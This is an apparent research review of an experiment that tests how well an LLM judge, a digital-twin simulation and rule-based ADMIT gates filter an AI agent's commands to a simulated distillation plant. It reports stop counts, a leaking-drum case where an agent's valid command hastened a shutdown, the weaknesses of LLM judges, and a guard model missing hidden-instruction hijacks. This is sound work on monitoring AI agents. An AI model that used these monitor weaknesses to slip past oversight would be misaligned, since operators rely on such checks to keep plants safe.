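In every configuration, software first checks that a proposed command is valid: the equipment must exist and the value must be within the permitted range. The first configuration has no other check, so the system carries out the first valid proposal. In the other four, the agent gets up to four attempts at each decision.

The second configuration adds a judge, another call to the same language model. Its instructions are to consider whether the action addresses the suspected fault, pushes the plant in the right direction, is proportionate and avoids moving towards a protective limit. The judge receives the measurements and the diagnosis but runs no simulation. If it rejects every attempt, the system issues no new command, and the controllers and interlocks keep operating as before.

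The third check is a digital twin. It copies the plant's current state and runs the copy forward for 30 minutes under the proposal, and again with no action. It accepts a proposal that returns the plant to normal for at least two minutes without breaking a protective limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm. If no proposal achieves this, the twin ranks those that avoid a stop first, followed by those that delay it longest. The system carries out the best proposal if it beats doing nothing, and consults the agent again 10 minutes later. An earlier design by the same group, *From Detection to Action* (2026), also simulates an agent's actions before they reach the plant.

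The fourth check consists of rules called the ADMIT gates, which Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, describe in detail. The agent fills in a form for each proposal, and software puts the form through four gates:

- T0 checks that the form is complete and its references are valid.
- T1 checks that the evidence it cites is in a log of trusted measurements and alarms, and is the kind of evidence the command requires. The agent's own diagnosis doesn't count.
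- T2 checks that it names the relevant hazard.
- T3 checks that the agent has the authority to give the command, that the plant's current mode allows it, and that the agent has followed the required procedure. Some actions also need a recovery plan.

One failed gate blocks the action, however good the rest of the form is. Misra and colleagues calculate an overall score only for actions that pass every gate. Authority and procedure count for 20% of that score. If they scored every action this way, an action with no authority and full marks for everything else would get 0.80 and could outrank a permitted one.

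No language model evaluates the gates, so the same form always gets the same verdict. But the verdict depends on the plant profile, a description of the plant's procedures, hazards and limits that engineers write and review. Misra and colleagues warn that a missing procedure or incorrect limit in the profile can produce misleading verdicts.

The fifth check adds a gate called T4, which is a 30-minute rollout. For a measurement $s$ with normal value $s_{\text{nom}}$ and upper limit $L$, it calculates the remaining safety margin as

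$$m = \frac{L - s}{L - s_{\text{nom}}}.$$

T4 blocks an action if the rollout crosses a protective limit, or if the lowest margin is more than 0.2 below what it would be with no action. Column pressure is normally 1.0 bar and has a limit of 1.35 bar. If it would peak at 1.07 bar with no action, the lowest margin is 0.8, and T4 blocks any action that would take the pressure above 1.14 bar.

T4 and the twin can therefore lead to different decisions from the same prediction. If every plan leads to a stop, T4 blocks them all, even if one would delay the stop by 15 minutes, whereas the twin would carry out that plan. The delay could save the plant, because in these scenarios the fault ends 10 minutes after the unattended plant would have stopped.

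### Results

Vyas and Mercangöz used two schedules for the agent's decisions. On the repeated schedule, the agent could act every five minutes for as long as the monitoring software detected a fault. On the event-driven schedule, it acted once when a problem appeared, and again mainly after a new top-priority alarm or another pump failure. OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano ran on both schedules, and three small open models ran only on the event-driven one. There were 500 runs, one for each combination. The table shows the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, with the mean time per decision in brackets.

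| Agent and schedule | No check | Judge | Twin | Gates T0–T3 | Gates and rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, repeated | 9 (21 s) | 11 (29 s) | 5 (167 s) | 5 (42 s) | 6 (143 s) |
| GPT-5 nano, event-driven | 7 (8 s) | 6 (20 s) | 7 (118 s) | 5 (28 s) | 7 (99 s) |
| Qwen3 8B, event-driven | 7 (66 s) | 7 (96 s) | 7 (336 s) | 8 (219 s) | 7 (398 s) |
| Mistral 7B, event-driven | 7 (76 s) | 7 (66 s) | 7 (405 s) | 7 (196 s) | 7 (361 s) |
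| Llama 3.2 3B, event-driven | 13 (138 s) | 15 (164 s) | 12 (109 s) | 7 (90 s) | 9 (191 s) |

The agent made more difference than most of the checks. On the event-driven schedule, GPT-5 nano with no check reduced the stops from 18 to 7, and adding the best check removed only two more.

The many sevens in the table probably reflect the seven especially hard scenarios among the 20. In four of these the column's condenser lost most of its cooling, and in the other three a drum leaked. In a separate analysis of the four cooling cases, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would keep the plant within its limits, though a sequence of actions might. A filter that chooses among an agent's proposals can't keep the plant within its limits if none of the proposals would. A check can therefore add little once an agent handles the easier faults on its own.

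Repeated decisions gave the agent more opportunities to do harm. In one scenario, a hydrogen release valve gradually lost capacity. In both the run with no check and the run with the judge, the agent kept lowering the feed rate and changing the pressure target. The plant stopped at about 237 minutes in one run and 246 in the other, roughly 50 minutes to an hour after the valve had recovered. The twin selected an action that kept the plant running. The extra opportunities for harm may explain why the twin helped on the repeated schedule but not on the event-driven one. But the schedules also differed in their methods of diagnosis and in the feedback after a rejection, so the number of decisions may not be the cause.

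Adding the rollout to the gates produced more stops than the gates alone in three rows of the table, the same number in one, and fewer in one. This may be because T4 does not release an action that only delays a stop, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

### The leaking drum

The clearest example of a harmful command came from a scenario in which a drum starts to leak at minute 10. The drum collects the liquid that condenses at the top of the column. Normally about 153 kilomoles (a unit of amount of substance) flow in each hour. The column takes back 80 as reflux, which the separation needs, and 73 leave as product. The leak drains another 100 kilomoles an hour. An interlock stops the plant when the drum is nearly empty.

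With no agent, the level controller reacts to the falling level by cutting the flow of product. If it cuts that flow to zero and the other flows stay normal, the drum loses

$$80 + 100 - 153 = 27$$

kilomoles an hour. The plant stops at about 46 minutes.

When GPT-5 nano made repeated decisions with no check, it lowered the target for the drum's level. The level was then closer to the target, so the controller let out more product. At the normal outflow rate, the drum loses 100 kilomoles an hour, almost four times as much. The plant stopped at about 23 minutes, so the agent cut the time between the leak and the stop from 36 minutes to 13.

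The command was valid, and an operator might sensibly choose the new target on another day. The gates T0 to T3 could also have released it if the form was in order, because they don't predict the drum's level. A 30-minute rollout predicts the level and shows the stop. In the run with the twin, the system instead reduced the feed rate and raised the target temperature at the top of the column. With the higher target, the column needed less reflux, so enough liquid stayed in the drum until the leak ended.

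A 30-minute rollout was only just long enough. If nobody acts, a stop occurs at minute 46. A rollout that starts at minute 12 ends at minute 42, so doing nothing would appear to avoid the stop. With repeated decisions, a later rollout can correct this error, but on the event-driven schedule the agent might have to wait for another alarm before running one.

### Why the gates helped the smallest model

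The largest improvement in the table is for Llama 3.2 3B, which had 13 stops with no check, 12 with the twin and 7 with the gates. Vetoes probably explain little of this. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama issued no commands when it had no check, but with the gates it started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes of the fault.

The set-up seems to have prompted the model to act, perhaps through the form, which made it link a command to evidence and a procedure, or through the reasons it received after a rejection. Planning also differed, since both configurations with gates had a language model draw up a recovery plan first. The experiment can't separate these effects. A useful comparison would keep the form and the planner but release every valid command. If Llama still had about seven stops, the blocking itself would have contributed little.

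### Language models as judges

The judge did worse than no check in two rows of the table, better in one and the same in two. Vyas and Mercangöz report that it made both kinds of mistake on the repeated schedule, releasing some actions that came before a stop and blocking others that could have helped.

One likely problem is that the judge and the agent were the same model. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 open models on tasks such as mathematics, logic and factual questions. Checking helped least when a model checked its own answers, and most when the checker came from a different family of models. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have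 made the same mistake.

Using a different model as the judge may not catch more errors. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in code and documents. A strong model from another developer was not significantly better at finding them than the original model in a fresh session. The two found partly different errors, so using both may help. But this is a small study by one author, who excluded some records of uncertain origin.

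The latest judges also make mistakes. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 as judges of other agents' work. The models sometimes accepted partial evidence as full compliance, and sometimes added requirements that were not in the instructions. On average, only 16% to 21% of their errors overlapped. Requiring approval from two such judges would therefore catch more bad actions, but it would also block more good ones.

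Rules can do better than a language model judge when experts can write down what is dangerous. In *AgentTrust* (2026), a mainly rule-based system correctly judged 95% of actions by software agents, compared with 82.3% for the language model DeepSeek-V3. The rules took a millisecond or two, while each call to a model added 200 to 600 milliseconds. The developers tested their own system, so an independent comparison might show a smaller gap.

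### How far the results can be trusted

With one run per combination, small differences in the table mean little. If two checks were equally good, each scenario in which their results differed would be as likely to favor one as the other. The chance that $k$ such scenarios all favor the same check is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

GPT-5 nano had 7 stops with no check and 5 with the gates on the event-driven schedule. At best, the outcomes differ in two scenarios and both favor the gates, but two differing scenarios would favor the same check by chance half the time. For the 9 and 5 stops on the repeated schedule, the equivalent probability is 12.5%. For Llama's 13 and 7 it is about 3%, but the table allows 50 comparisons between checks, so one or two differences of that size could easily arise by chance. Running the same scenarios again would add little for the three open models,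 because their settings removed most of the randomness from their answers. Varying the size and timing of the faults would be more informative.

The twin was an exact copy of the plant, including its hidden faults, so the experiment leaves out model error. A twin of a real plant would not be exact, and it would first need a diagnosis of the faults. The rule-based diagnosis in the event-driven runs ranked a true fault first in 14 of the 20 scenarios. In the other six, a twin set up with that diagnosis would have simulated the wrong problem.

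The gates also had an advantage. Their plant profile included the 20 benchmark cases, and both researchers who ran the experiment had helped write the ADMIT white paper. The result for Llama would be more convincing if another team had written the profile without seeing the faults.

The simulated clock also stopped while the agent and the check were working. In the fastest scenario, a reflux pump fails at minute 10 and the plant stops about 414 seconds (6.9 minutes) later. Mistral took 405 seconds on average to reach a decision with the twin. On a running clock, it would have had nine seconds left to start the spare pump, even if the system had noticed the failure at once. GPT-5 nano would have had about five minutes left with the twin and more than six with the gates.

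Simulation causes most of the twin's delay. In GPT-5 nano's event-driven runs, it took 117 of the 147 minutes spent on decisions. Each rollout moves a 113-variable model forward through at least 300 steps of a tenth of a minute each, and one decision can require several rollouts. TwinGridShield was far quicker because it calculated only a single state. Money was not an obstacle, since the 100 event-driven runs with GPT-5 nano cost a total of $1.58 in model fees.

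Finally, all four agents were small models. A stronger agent may make fewer mistakes for a check to catch, just as GPT-5 nano made fewer than Llama. But more capability and information don't always help. In a side test on six scenarios that had gone badly, GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini received extra descriptions of how the plant works, but in several runs both still proposed increasing the reflux while the drum was draining.

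### What to measure

A count of vetoes doesn't show whether a filter works well. On the repeated schedule, the twin accepted GPT-5 nano's first proposal in only 3% of decisions, mostly because few proposals could return the plant fully to normal. The gates often rejected forms with a missing procedure step or a citation that was not in the log, though the command itself may have been right. On the event-driven schedule, the agent could correct the form and resubmit the same command, so one command could count as both a veto and a release.

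Lu and colleagues use a better measure, which they call verifier gain. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share that were correct before checking. If a fraction $q$ of proposals are acceptable, and the filter accepts a fraction $a$ of those and $b$ of the rest, the gain is

$$\frac{qa}{qa + (1-q)\,b} - q.$$

Suppose 60% of an agent's proposals are acceptable, and the filter accepts 90% of those and 20% of the rest. Then 87% of released actions are acceptable, a gain of 27 percentage points. If 95% of the agent's proposals are acceptable, the gain from the same filter is only about 4 points. A filter that vetoes half of all proposals at random does not change the percentage of acceptable actions.

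Verifier gain is calculated as if the agent could keep trying until the filter accepts a proposal, and there isn't time for that in a plant. With the first agent, a very strict filter that accepts 10% of acceptable proposals and 1% of unacceptable ones would have a gain of 34 points, higher than before. But it would accept only 6.4% of all proposals, so 77% of decisions would end with no action after four independent attempts. In most of these scenarios, taking no action leads to a plant stop.

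An operator needs to know the rates of false acceptances and false blocks, and how often the whole system, including its fallback, results in a breach. The rates depend on the kind of violation. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard, a model that screens text for harmful content, caught 85% of violations in one set of examples but only 54% in another, which consisted of attempts to hijack an agent through instructions hidden in its data. It blocked about 10% of harmless cases in both sets.

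In the offline test of the ADMIT gates, an agent submitted proposals that were meant to be inadmissible, and the gates blocked them in 12 of 20 cases. Vyas and Mercangöz describe those 12 cases but don't explain the other eight. They add that the test doesn't estimate how the gates would perform on arbitrary proposals.

### Choosing between rules and simulation

Rules suit limits on authority, evidence and procedure, which need no forecast. They also suit situations in which the right response is already known, such as starting the spare when a pump fails. Engineers can use a simulator in advance to confirm that this response works across many plant states and write it as a rule. The live check then takes almost no time, which matters when the plant will stop in seven minutes.

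Simulation is worth the delay when an action affects other parts of the system, as it did in the leaking drum case, provided there is time to wait for the result and the operator has measured the simulator's error.

Many plants have limits of both kinds. Applying the rules first makes sense there, so that the simulator doesn't spend minutes on a command the agent has no authority to give. The simulator can then rank the remaining proposals, as the twin does. OperAItor did not test this combination.

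Neither method helps when an instruction is ambiguous, because a simulator can't predict which of two tanks the operator meant. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) describes KnowNo, a robot planner that handles this case. A language model scores the possible next actions, and the planner keeps those that score above a threshold set from examples with known answers. If exactly one action remains, the robot carries it out; otherwise, it asks a person.
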